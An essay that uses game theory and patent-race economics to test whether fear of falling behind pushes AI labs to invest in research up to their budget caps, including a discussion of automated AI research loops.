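# The arms race among AI developers: does fear of falling behind push every lab to maximum research investment?

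## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An AI arms race is a competition in which developers of advanced AI speed up because they fear that someone else will reach a powerful capability first. People use the phrase for rivalry between states, above all the United States and China, and between the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies, known in the field as labs, spend enormous sums on research. One common explanation is fear. On this account, if falling behind would be catastrophic, each lab will invest everything it can once a rival gets close.

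Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. One capability matters far more than the rest. The usual candidate is the automation of AI research, because a lab whose systems can build better systems might pull away for good.
2. Reaching this critical capability late is catastrophic for a lab.
3. Investing more in research raises a lab's chance of reaching it first.
4. Labs cannot see exactly how close their rivals are.
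5. So each lab invests up to its limit as a rival draws near.

The "limit" in line 5 is the lab's budget cap, the most it can invest given its money, chips, electric power and staff. "Catastrophic" in premise 2 means catastrophic for the lab that loses. It does not refer to a disaster that the technology inflicts on everyone, including the winner. The stake is the difference between winning and falling behind, which equals the gain from winning (V) plus the loss from losing (L).

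Line 5 does not follow logically from the other four. Under premise 3, extra investment helps by an unspecified amount, so a lab could accept premises 1 to 4 and still keep its last ten billion dollars in the bank because spending it would barely improve its odds. The effect of premise 4 on investment is also unclear, since a lab that cannot see its rival's progress may overestimate or underestimate it. Finding the further assumptions needed to reach line 5 requires modeling the situation as a game.

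### Two labs and one table

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The players here are two labs. A strategy is a player's plan of action, and in the simplest version each lab has two: it can race, which means developing at full speed, or pace, which means holding capabilities to the speed at which safety work advances. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, drew up a payoff table to represent the case for racing to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as able as the best humans across the board). With labs in place of their "agents", and pacing in place of not racing, it looks like this:

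| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. If Lab A expects B to pace, A gets 4 from racing and 3 from pacing. If A expects B to race, A gets 2 from racing and 0 from pacing. Racing is A's best response in both cases, meaning the choice with the highest expected payoff given what A expects B to do. A strategy that is best whatever the rival does is called a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both labs race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced, which makes this game a prisoner's dilemma.

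Mutual racing is also the table's only equilibrium, a set of choices in which each lab's choice is a best response to the other's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models states choosing between racing and pausing, describes the same idea as stability, meaning that no player can gain by changing course alone.

Suppose that racing alone brings 2 (an illustrative figure) instead of 4, perhaps because the lead would not last or because the rush makes an accident likely. A still does best to race if B races, but if B paces, A now gets 3 by pacing and only 2 by racing. Racing is no longer dominant, and there are two equilibria, one where both labs race and one where both pace. This is a kind of coordination game called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, because players can reach the good outcome if they trust each other to choose it.

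Economists speak of incomplete information when players do not know each other's progress, costs or intentions and have to act on probabilities. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give a simple rule for the two-company case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. For each option, a company multiplies each payoff by the probability of the rival's choice and adds the results, then takes the option with the larger total. Let p be the probability that Lab A assigns to B pacing. In the changed game, pacing has an expected payoff of 3p for Lab A, and racing has a payoff of 2 whatever B does. So A paces if p is above two-thirds and races if it is below, and a modest loss of trust can switch it from pacing to racing.

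In the original prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. That is more than 3p, the value of holding back, for every probability p, so A's beliefs about B don't affect its choice.

This is a problem for people who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma and also stress how little labs know about each other. If racing were dominant, a lab would race whether its rival was near or far, visible or hidden. Premise 4 would be unnecessary, and the lab would already be at full speed, unable to speed up "as a rival draws near". The same tension appears in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the case for racing. One of its four assumptions is that some other actor is already racing or is likely to start, since otherwise there would be no urgent need to race. A player in a coordination game reasons this way. The more charitable reading is that the payoffs change as the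 gap closes. Full speed gains a lab little when its rival is three years behind, but it may gain a great deal when the rival is three weeks behind, and a milder game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma. On that reading, the claim is about how payoffs depend on the distance between labs, which a single payoff table cannot show.

Whether a lab should race can depend on small differences in the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in no one's self-interest, and they revise their table to fit. They cut the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead might not bring domination over the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, because a racer still ties with a pacer when the rival paces (3 each) and does better when the rival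 races (1 against 0). A lab with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. In a real coordination game, the payoff of racing alone would have to be lower than that of pacing together. They may well believe that it is, since they note that catastrophes such as human extinction could be worse than an adversary's domination, but their numbers don't include this possibility. They also argue that an actor who holds back makes its rivals less likely to race, an effect that a table of one-off, simultaneous choices can't represent.

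A more basic limit is that the table offers only two options, while research investment can be any amount up to a lab's budget cap. Even if full speed beats pacing, some level in between might beat both, and a lab that settles on 70% of its cap is not doing what line 5 predicts.

### Investing more, cutting safety, releasing early

Writers on AI races often conflate three decisions a lab can make: putting more money, chips and people into research; skimping on safety work to make more progress with the same resources; and releasing or using a system before it is ready. The claim in line 5 is about investment, but much of the formal literature is about the other two decisions.

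Economists have modelled investment races for decades. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models whether AI firms can sustain pacing, traces this work back to Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). Their models use a single investment choice to relate market structure to the intensity and speed of research, and are the closest to the claim.

The best-known AI race model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is about safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a model in which each competitor picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Capability, which stands for talent, money and other resources, is fixed from the start, so no team can decide to invest more. In *To regulate or not* (2019), players also choose between safe and unsafe development, and those who choose unsafe development avoid the cost of safety and move faster.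 Askell and colleagues are also writing about safety when they say that companies "cooperate", and they state that companies that agree to stop competing on safety can go on competing in research and development. An industry could therefore solve its safety problem while every lab still spends to the limit. Labs could also keep their budgets flat and gain speed by testing less.

A recent experimental game shows how easily a choice about safety can be confused with a choice about research investment. In the two-player race that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) adopts from Domingos and Han, two companies choose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. A company that plays Safe earns 1.0 if its opponent is also Safe and 0.6 if the opponent is Unsafe. A company that plays Unsafe earns 2.4 and 2.0 respectively. Unsafe is therefore the dominant choice within a round, but the round is not a prisoner's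 dilemma, because two Unsafe companies earn more than two Safe ones. At the end, the company in front may lose everything it has earned, with a probability that depends on the risk it has built up. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) sounds like direct support for line 5, but participants in that experiment chose how safely to develop and did not set research budgets.

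Some formal models and political arguments deal specifically with early release. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all contest in which players decide whether to wait or deploy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that any policy slowing American model releases, "even by a month", could let foreign models race ahead, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). His claim is about release dates, and a lab could accept it without spending more on research.

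Decisions about research spending, safety testing and release dates interact. A lab that has reached its budget cap cannot spend more to go faster, so it has to respond to pressure for speed in other ways, most obviously by cutting safety testing or releasing models earlier. But evidence that labs take these shortcuts does not show that they invest as much as they can in research.

### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

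Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the argument its most quoted form in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to bring a decisive military advantage, and thinks that being even months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". He thinks an arms control agreement would be unstable because each side would have an incentive to break out of it and would fear that the other would do so.

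Aschenbrenner's argument includes premises 1, 2 and 5, but it is about the United States and China. Applying it to labs needs a separate argument, because an American lab that loses to another American lab has not lost its national security, and a company cannot mobilise an economy to raise its budget cap. Aschenbrenner also expects China to negotiate once the United States is clearly going to win, so even on his account, a rival that is hopelessly behind stops racing.

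Among lab leaders, Zuckerberg has come closest to making the claim about investment. In September 2025, when Meta was planning to invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, he said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion" would be very unfortunate but that the risk of building too slowly was higher (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). His example was a company that builds on the assumption that superintelligence is five years away, when it turns out to be possible in three. This is a fear of being late for the technology, and it would apply even to a company with no close rival.

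Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, is a harder case for the argument. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, he said that "the biggest risk could be missing out", a week after Google had announced about $75 billion of capital spending for the year, according to Baystreet.ca's *Google CEO says biggest risk in AI is 'missing out'*. Lake (2025) reported in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won’t be just one winner* that, three months later, he said the AI race would not have just one winner. Pichai was spending heavily while rejecting the winner-takes-all view that makes premises 1 and 2 so frightening. So large budgets alone cannot show that the argument motivates the people who set them.

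Other people in the industry describe the trap because they want to get out of it. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 for an international framework to slow development, saying that no lab can ease off alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this the classic prisoner's dilemma, and a report for the research organisation RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon uses the same term in its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts part of the argument but resists its conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full stop, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first, but says that developers need to slow down.

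The critics dispute different steps of the argument. Askell and colleagues doubt that being first is always worth so much, because a later company can copy the leader's research, knows more about the market and faces clearer regulation. They also point out that AI development may be a perpetual race in which no single capability decides everything. Labs would still want to hurry in such a race, especially when the gap between them is small. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but argue that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because the race itself is so dangerous that cooperation is the sounder strategy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* likewise accepts that the costs of a race could exceed the benefits of winning it, and argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

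In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, grants that the developers are going fast and say they are racing. She disputes that going fast is clearly good for them, "even selfishly". A lab can race by mistake, so the fact that it is racing does not show that racing was its best response.

Testing the claim therefore takes both theory and evidence, in this order:

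1. Work out a lab's best response, and see whether it reaches the budget cap.
2. Estimate what falling behind would really cost a lab.
3. Add uncertainty about how close the rival is.
4. Add the danger that the technology harms everyone, whoever builds it.
5. Let labs watch and answer each other over time.
6. Compare the result with experiments and earlier technology races.
7. Compare it with what AI companies spend.
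8. Compare it with the labs' decisions to slow down or press on.

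## Working out a lab's best response

To see whether a lab would go all the way to its budget cap, we have to let it choose any amount below the cap. Suppose two labs are after the same critical capability, and each knows the other's costs and prospects. Lab A invests x and its rival invests y. A's chance of getting there first is

x / (x + y)

so a lab that puts in twice as much as its rival wins two times out of three. A formula that turns investments into chances of winning is called a contest function. This one goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use the same family of functions in their leading example of AI competition. It is a convenient assumption and not a finding about AI research. More investment always helps, but each extra unit helps less than the one before.

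### A contest between two labs

If A wins it gains V, if it loses it suffers L, and each unit of investment costs c. Its expected payoff is V times its chance of winning, minus L times its chance of losing, minus cx. With the stake S = V + L, that rearranges to

S·x/(x + y) − L − cx

The L in the middle is the same whatever A invests, so only the stake affects its choice. A lab that hopes to gain 200 and fears nothing will invest exactly as much as a lab that hopes to gain 100 and fears losing 100. (This assumes that A suffers L even if it never enters the race. If staying out spared it the loss, a large L would be a reason to quit.)

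One more unit of investment raises A's chance of winning by about y/(x + y)². A keeps investing until that extra chance, multiplied by the stake, is worth no more than the unit costs:

S·y/(x + y)² = c

Solving for x gives A's best response:

x = √(Sy/c) − y

Once y reaches S/c, the best response is to invest nothing. The rival faces the same problem, so in the symmetric equilibrium each lab invests S/(4c).

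Take some illustrative numbers: V = 100, c = 1 and a budget cap of 50 for each lab.

| Loss from losing (L) | Stake (S) | Each lab's investment without a cap | With a cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 300 | 400 | 100 | 50 |

The claim that fear drives labs to their caps fails in the first row and holds in the other two. For two equal labs, it holds when the stake is at least four times the cost of investing up to the cap. A stake described as "catastrophic" isn't necessarily that large, and a large enough prize would drive labs to their caps without any catastrophe.

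Both labs would gain by holding back together. They have even odds whether each spends 50 or 5, so spending 5 would save each lab 45. With a loss of 300, the cap leaves both labs better off because it stops each from spending another 50 that wouldn't change the odds.

The claim that every lab invests the maximum is harder to defend, since labs have different caps. A rich lab with a poor rival can stop well short of its cap even when the stake is high enough to push the rival to its own. For example, if the stake stays at 400 and the rival's cap at 50, but A's cap is 200, the rival invests its full 50 while A's best response is about 91, less than half its cap.

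A invests more as the rival's investment rises from zero to S/(4c), and less as it rises further. With a stake of 100, A invests 25 when the rival invests 25, about 21 when the rival invests 50, 9 when the rival invests 81, and nothing when the rival invests 100. Economists call this the discouragement effect. A competitor that is far behind invests less because extra effort is unlikely to change the result.

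If a lab stands to lose enough by falling behind, it will match an investment that would otherwise have discouraged it. When L rises from 0 to 100, the stake becomes 200, and A answers a rival's 50 with 50 instead of 21. This is the most favourable result for the argument from fear, because A would otherwise have let its rival outspend it. But even with the larger stake, a rival that invested 200 would discourage A.

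With n identical labs, each lab's chance of winning is its share of total investment, and each invests (n − 1)S/(n²c). At a stake of 200, each lab invests 50 if there are two labs, about 44 if there are three and 32 if there are five. Adding labs raises total investment but lowers each lab's own, so under this formula each lab is less likely to invest to its limit in a more crowded race. Five labs, for example, need a stake of about 313 before they all reach a cap of 50, compared with 200 for two labs.

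Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets the opposite result: more labs make each lab race harder. The results differ because shared danger, rather than money, restrains the labs in Gan's model. Speed adds to a danger that threatens all of them, but each lab counts only its own share of the added danger, and that share shrinks as labs join. A rough equivalent in the simple contest is to let each lab pay only c/n per unit, which makes its investment (n − 1)S/(nc), and that rises with n. Gan's result also depends on the assumption that the industry's total danger at a given research effort stays the same however many labs there are. If each additional lab brings its own danger, research effort per lab can fall.

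The contest function also sets how much investment matters, and that setting is a guess. A common generalisation raises each lab's investment to a power r before comparing them, and the two-lab equilibrium becomes rS/(4c). If r is one-half, because luck or talent counts for more than money, each lab invests 25 instead of 50 at a stake of 200, and the cap doesn't bind until the stake reaches 400. Gan's baseline illustrates how weak the link between resources and speed could be. A lab that halves the share of its computing power used for research, from 50% to 25%, completes the critical period in 22.1 months instead of 18, partly because its stock of chips keeps growing. But these are assumptions about a scenario. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose a 50% research share, so the model can't be evidence that they would.

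### Why the loss has to be finite

Investment grows with the stake, but an infinite loss L would give A no reason to invest up to the cap. A's chance of losing is y/(x + y), which is above zero at every level of investment as long as the rival invests anything. An infinite loss multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so A's expected payoff is minus infinity whether it invests 50, 1 or nothing, and no choice is better than any other.

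People who call falling behind infinitely bad probably don't mean it literally. They may mean that the loss is enormous but finite, in which case the formula applies and one can check whether the loss is large enough. In the two-lab example, it has to be at least 100.

Or they may mean that avoiding defeat comes before everything else. Such a lab ranks its options by the chance of losing and considers money only to break ties. It always invests up to its cap, because every extra unit lowers the chance of losing a little. The conclusion follows, but only for a lab that would spend its last ten billion dollars to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 50.1%. It would do the same against a rival ten years behind, so a rival catching up would again make no difference. And if the lab gave the same absolute priority to avoiding a second disaster, such as bankruptcy or a lethal accident, the rule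 would no longer determine how much to invest, since spending more would make one disaster less likely and the other more likely.

### Labs that only want to win

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, assume a similar goal. Each team wants the highest possible chance of winning, provided it expects at least to break even. The model is an all-pay contest, in which losers don't get their investment back.

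If a team invests x and its rival invests y, the team's chance of winning is a·x/(b + x + y). Here a, between 0 and 1, is the best chance the team could have given its technology and talent, and b measures how hard the problem is. If b is above zero, a team can fail even without a rival. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and each unit of investment costs c.

More investment always improves the odds, so a team keeps going until the break-even restriction stops it. Its expected winnings equal its costs when b + x + y = a/c. The most that the two teams together can invest before this team starts to lose money is therefore

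ρ = a/c − b

which Naudé and Dimitri call the team's competition coefficient. The team's best response is ρ − y, and zero if its rival already invests ρ or more.

Two teams with different coefficients cannot both be at their break-even points, because total investment would have to equal two different numbers. Suppose both teams have b = 10 and c = 0.01, with a = 0.8 for the stronger team and a = 0.7 for the weaker, so their coefficients are 70 and 60. If the stronger team invests 70, the weaker would lose money on its first unit, so it invests nothing. If the weaker team invested 60, the stronger would add 10, and the weaker would then lose money and cut back. These steps would repeat until the weaker team invested nothing. With any number of teams, only the one with the highest coefficient invests.

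The strongest team does seem to invest the maximum, at least up to the point where it stops breaking even, and every other team invests nothing. The leader invests 70 whether the other team's coefficient is 10 or 69, so a rival catching up changes nothing unless the two tie exactly. In a tie, every way of dividing the 70 between them is an equilibrium.

Naudé and Dimitri infer that only a few teams, perhaps half a dozen, will compete seriously for AGI. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the model, in which only one team competes seriously unless there is a tie. Their evidence is American patent applications in machine learning, which Amazon, IBM and Google dominated. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the leading applicants, so patents were a poor guide to who had the highest coefficient.

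The result also depends heavily on the teams' goal. Suppose the stronger team wants the highest expected profit, while the weaker still wants the best chance of winning. The stronger team's best response becomes

x = √((a/c)(b + y)) − (b + y)

which, with b at zero, has the same form as the best response in the simple contest. In the numerical example the stronger team now invests about 9 and the weaker about 51. A team that counts its money holds back, the other team no longer faces an opponent determined to spend to the limit, and it enters. Total investment falls from 70 to 60. Whether a lab races flat out, then, can depend on whether its managers want profit or victory, and on which of the two its rival believes they want.

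In Naudé and Dimitri's model, losing teams forfeit only what they invested. One can represent fear by assuming that any team that fails to win also suffers a further loss. This multiplies a by the stake, S, so a team's coefficient becomes aS/c − b. If the weaker team in the example had twice as much at stake as the stronger one, its coefficient would be 130 and it would be the only team investing, so fear can change which lab invests without making every lab invest.

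They also add a second prize, worth α, for an AI system that is commercially useful but not dominant. If the team's chance of getting this prize is d·x/(b + x + y), the team acts as if a had risen to a + αd, so its coefficient rises and it invests more. With α and d both at 0.2, the stronger team's investment rises from 70 to 74.

In the simple contest, a guaranteed consolation prize makes losing less frightening and so reduces investment. If V and L are both 100 and the loser is guaranteed 50, the stake falls from 200 to 150, and each lab's investment falls from 50 to 37.5. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, however, teams have to invest to have a chance at the second prize, so it gives them another reason to invest. A market would therefore calm the race if it still paid the runner-up for what it had already built, but intensify it if it paid only runners-up who kept up.

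### Rivals near and far

In both contests, investment raises a lab's chance of winning, but neither contest includes time or how close any lab is to the goal. The claim is about what happens as a rival gets close. The simplest way to add closeness is to give a lab a fixed amount of work and an uncertain deadline.

In this illustration, a lab has 24 units of work left. It can do 1 unit a month and finish in 24 months, or do 2 a month and finish in 12, at a total extra cost of 50. The rival's arrival time follows an exponential distribution, so its chance of arriving in the next month, if it has not arrived yet, never changes. If the rival's mean arrival time is m months, a lab that takes t months finishes first with probability e^(−t/m). The stake is 400.

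| Rival's mean arrival | Chance of being first at normal speed | At full speed | Gain from full speed | Gain times 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 81 |
| 12 months | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 93 |
| 3 months | below 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 7 |

Full speed is worth the extra 50 when the rival's mean arrival is 36 or 12 months away, but not when it is 3 months away, because the lab would then almost certainly lose at either speed.

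Between these cases, the gain rises to a peak of 0.25, when the rival's mean arrival is about 17 months away, and then falls sharply. Full speed is worthwhile when that arrival is between about 76 and about 6 months away. So the claim describes the lab's behaviour correctly for much of the rival's approach, but it is backwards for the last part, which people worry about most.

A larger stake moves the point at which the lab gives up, but every finite stake has such a point. If the stake is ten times larger, full speed is worthwhile even at a mean arrival of 3 months. But the required stake grows extremely fast as the mean arrival gets shorter. At 1 month, it would have to be about eight million to justify an extra cost of 50.

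"Near" can also mean either near the goal or near the other lab. A rival 3 months from the goal discourages a lab that has 24 units left. But if the lab has only 3 units left, doubling its speed raises its chance of finishing first from 0.37 to 0.61, so hurrying is clearly worthwhile. If maximum investment is the danger, the most dangerous moment is when two labs are close to each other and both are close to finishing.

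These numbers depend heavily on how random the rival's arrival time is. A rival with a mean arrival time of 36 months still has a 28% chance of arriving within the first year, so working faster helps the lab even when the rival seems far off. If the lab knew the rival would arrive in exactly 36 months, it could work at normal speed and still win by a year.

### What patent races add

In that illustration the rival ignores what the lab does, but real rivals watch and respond. In the 1980s, economists worked out the consequences for firms racing to a patent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* groups their papers under preemption, leapfrogging and the discouragement of laggards.

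Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, uses the analogy of a running race in which running is painful and running faster hurts more. A runner who starts well behind may decide that trying is futile, and then the leader has no need to run fast either. If labs behave this way, a wide gap between two labs slows both down.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with a model in which even a tiny lead is enough to make a rival quit. Each firm pays a fixed amount per month to stay in the race, and its monthly chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. One firm alone would make a profit, but two firms racing to the end would both expect to lose money. Suppose firm A starts slightly before firm B. If both stay in, A is the first to have enough experience to make continuing profitable even against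 a rival. From then on A will not leave, so B, which still expects a loss, will have to. B can foresee this and expects to lose money by staying until then, so it quits at once. It does so even if its chance of winning is almost as good as A's, because it can never become the favourite.

The result holds only if the race is too expensive for both firms to stay in to the end. If the stake is so large that both would rather stay in anyway, neither can drive the other out. A large loss from losing raises the stake just as a large prize does, so in this model the prospect of a catastrophic loss keeps a laggard in the race.

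Fear of falling behind doesn't always push every firm to maximum investment. In another of their models, two firms race to a finish, and each can take one step per period cheaply or two steps at more than double the cost. Each firm learns what the other did only at the end of the period. When they are level and close enough to the finish, both take double steps. A firm one step behind chooses at random, with weighted odds, between quitting and taking double steps, because it might catch up while the leader is taking single steps. A firm two steps behind quits, and the leader then takes single steps.

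A bigger prize makes no difference to a firm that is two steps behind, because even if it sprints and the leader doesn't, it will still be one step behind next period, and that position is worth nothing. But firms that are level sprint for longer when the prize is bigger. If a double step costs 20, for instance, raising the prize from 100 to 180 means they are certain to sprint for the last eight steps instead of the last four.

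This contradicts the simple contest, where a large enough stake could always bring a laggard back because an extra unit of investment always gives it some chance of winning. In the step model, the lab that has done the most work wins, and a laggard more than one step behind can't spend enough to draw level before the leader notices. Fudenberg and colleagues show that laggards compete when they have a real prospect of leapfrogging the leader. This can happen when research has stages and a lucky breakthrough in the first stage puts the follower in front, or when firms learn of each other's progress late. Halving that delay also halves the gap at which a follower gives up.

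Leapfrogging is probably easier in AI research than in the step model, since a new training method can make up for a lot of missing experience. But if the first lab to reach the critical capability gains a permanent lead, which is a premise of the argument, leapfrogging ends at that point, and a lab that expects to arrive second has less reason to keep spending.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, find that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. If competition affects its behaviour at all, it does so only in the first stage. Which player wins depends on how far each has to go, how efficiently each makes progress, how patient each is, and how much each values the prize. A lab that dreads losing counts as valuing the prize highly, so it could make its rival give up even while behind in capability.

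Vickers also describes an asymmetrical race that he and Harris studied, in which one player doesn't want to win and cares only about stopping its rival from winning. Fear is this player's only motive, so V is zero and its whole incentive is L. This gives it a strategic advantage and discourages its opponent. The argument about AI labs leaves out this possibility because it depends on one lab's fear always provoking its rival to spend more.

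These models leave out uncertainty about progress, and adding it brings the result closer to the original claim. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts increase as the gap between them shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find the same in a two-stage race, where the leader does more research and both firms step up their efforts if the follower catches up. In Vickers's tug-of-war version, a firm wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead. Effort drops markedly once either side has a lead, but neither side stops. So theory supports the idea that rivals work harder when they are close together, but this doesn't mean they work as hard as they can. A later laboratory experiment, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the 1987 theory only limited support.

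Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, disputes the part about followers. He points out that in the earlier models with uncertainty, what a firm has learned within a stage does not affect its chance of success. In his model, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends on both its current research and its stock of knowledge from past research. A firm with a large stock can do less research because its existing knowledge still contributes to its chance of success. The follower has less knowledge to rely on, and eventually it does more research than the leader. Doraszelski argues that this fits the evidence better, since several studies of real industries found laggards trying to catch up. It also means that total spending need not peak when the firms are level.

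His result is the best support patent-race theory offers for the idea that a lab will spend heavily because it is behind. Two qualifications matter for AI. First, if knowledge has increasing returns, so that each addition helps more than the last, the follower may work less than the leader early in the race. Automated AI research, in which better systems speed up the building of still better ones, is a plausible case. Second, when a rival's knowledge grows, a firm in Doraszelski's model invests more if its own stock of knowledge is already large and less if it is small.

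## Estimating what falling behind would cost a lab

So far, L, the loss from losing the race, has been an arbitrary number. A stake of four times their budget caps is enough to drive two equal labs to spend the maximum, but whether real labs face a stake that large depends on what they would lose. People who call lagging "catastrophic" mean at least four different things.

Commercial failure is the only one of these losses that would appear in a company's accounts. A lab with second-best models may lose customers, then investors, then staff. If it goes bankrupt, its shareholders can lose everything they put in, but no more. Suppose a company worth 800 can invest at most 200 and faces an identical rival. Winning would only preserve what it has, so V is zero. If losing would wipe the company out, the stake is 800, exactly four times the cap, and it invests the full 200. If it would keep half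 its value after losing, the stake is 400 and it invests 100. In this example, the threat of commercial loss can push the company to maximum investment only if falling behind would come close to destroying it.

A lab that falls behind may also lose influence over how AI is built, because labs near the front can propose rules for everyone else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate their computing power. OpenAI has similarly proposed that labs publish signs that AI is speeding up the development of its successors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Since both labs can make such proposals at once, influence seems to require being near the front,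 but not first. A founder who started a lab to shape the technology would care about losing this influence. Most shareholders would care only if it cost them money, and a state can influence labs by passing laws.

Most writers on national AI races fear domination by the winner. They call the danger a decisive strategic advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define as a technological lead big enough for "complete world domination". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) puts being overtaken by a rival first among the three dangers of a race between the United States and China. A state would include domination by a rival in estimating what it could lose by falling behind. A company as such would not, since its shareholders would suffer along with everyone else. But a founder who controls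 the company can make it act on fears that shareholders would leave out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, like Amodei, wants democratic countries to develop AGI before authoritarian ones. That is a reason to outspend a Chinese lab, but a poor reason for Anthropic to outspend OpenAI unless Amodei thinks that OpenAI's leaders would abuse such power themselves.

A lab may also count the harm a careless rival might do to the public. A founder who sees a rival's victory as a public disaster may weigh this harm heavily, while a company would count only the damage to its own business. This harm is awkward to include in L because finishing first doesn't remove it. The careless lab can still finish second and do the same harm, unless the winner can stop it or persuade it to use safer methods. A state that fears a careless lab at home doesn't need to outrun it, because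 the state can regulate it.

### How a lead could compound

All four losses get worse if the loser can never catch up. The main argument that it couldn't is about AI systems that do AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider a system that can handle the whole research cycle by itself, from choosing a question and designing an experiment to building and testing the next model. For the lab that has it, the argument runs as follows:

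1. The lab runs many copies of the system, so its research effort jumps.
2. The copies find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips.
3. With better algorithms, those chips can run more copies, or cleverer ones.
4. Research effort rises again, and the lab goes back to step 2.

The loop needs no new chips, which is why Eth and Davidson think that AI could improve extremely fast even if hardware did not.

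Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In a simple version of the argument, let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI systems doing that research work twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson conclude from the evidence on past algorithmic progress that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

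For an arms race, what matters is how the loop affects the gap between two labs. Suppose that a follower is identical to the leader but six months behind, and that the first doubling takes six months. (The figures are illustrative.)

| Doublings the follower has completed | Leader's software advantage if r = 2 | Leader's software advantage if r = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2.9 times | 1.5 times |
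| 2 | 5.8 times | 1.25 times |
| 3 | 34 times | 1.1 times |

The follower stays six months behind in every row. That lag comes to matter far more if r is 2, but it soon hardly matters if r is one-half.

Even with a high r, the advantage wouldn't grow forever, because a given set of chips can do only so much. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's paper, models how far away the effective limits of software are. If the leader reaches those limits, an identical follower six months behind catches up six months later. So a compounding lead is temporary, and the follower's loss is permanent only if the leader uses that time to do something lasting, such as locking in the best customers, buying up the supply of chips or, if the leader is a state, disarming its rival.

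### Chips, returns and leaks

One objection to Eth and Davidson is that research needs computing power as well as researchers. Ten thousand automated researchers who share one lab's chips may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. EconoTimes reported that the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount, which suggests that they would rather lose a given share of headcount than the same share of computing power. Eth and Davidson accept that experiments need a lot of computing power and that training a new model from scratch takes months. They answer that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments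 and training runs, so these bottlenecks could ease as the feedback loop continues.

If chips remain scarce, the leader's advantage depends on who owns them. A lab with better software but half its rival's computing power could lose some of its lead, even with r above 1. This weakens the argument that the first lab to reach the critical capability wins the race.

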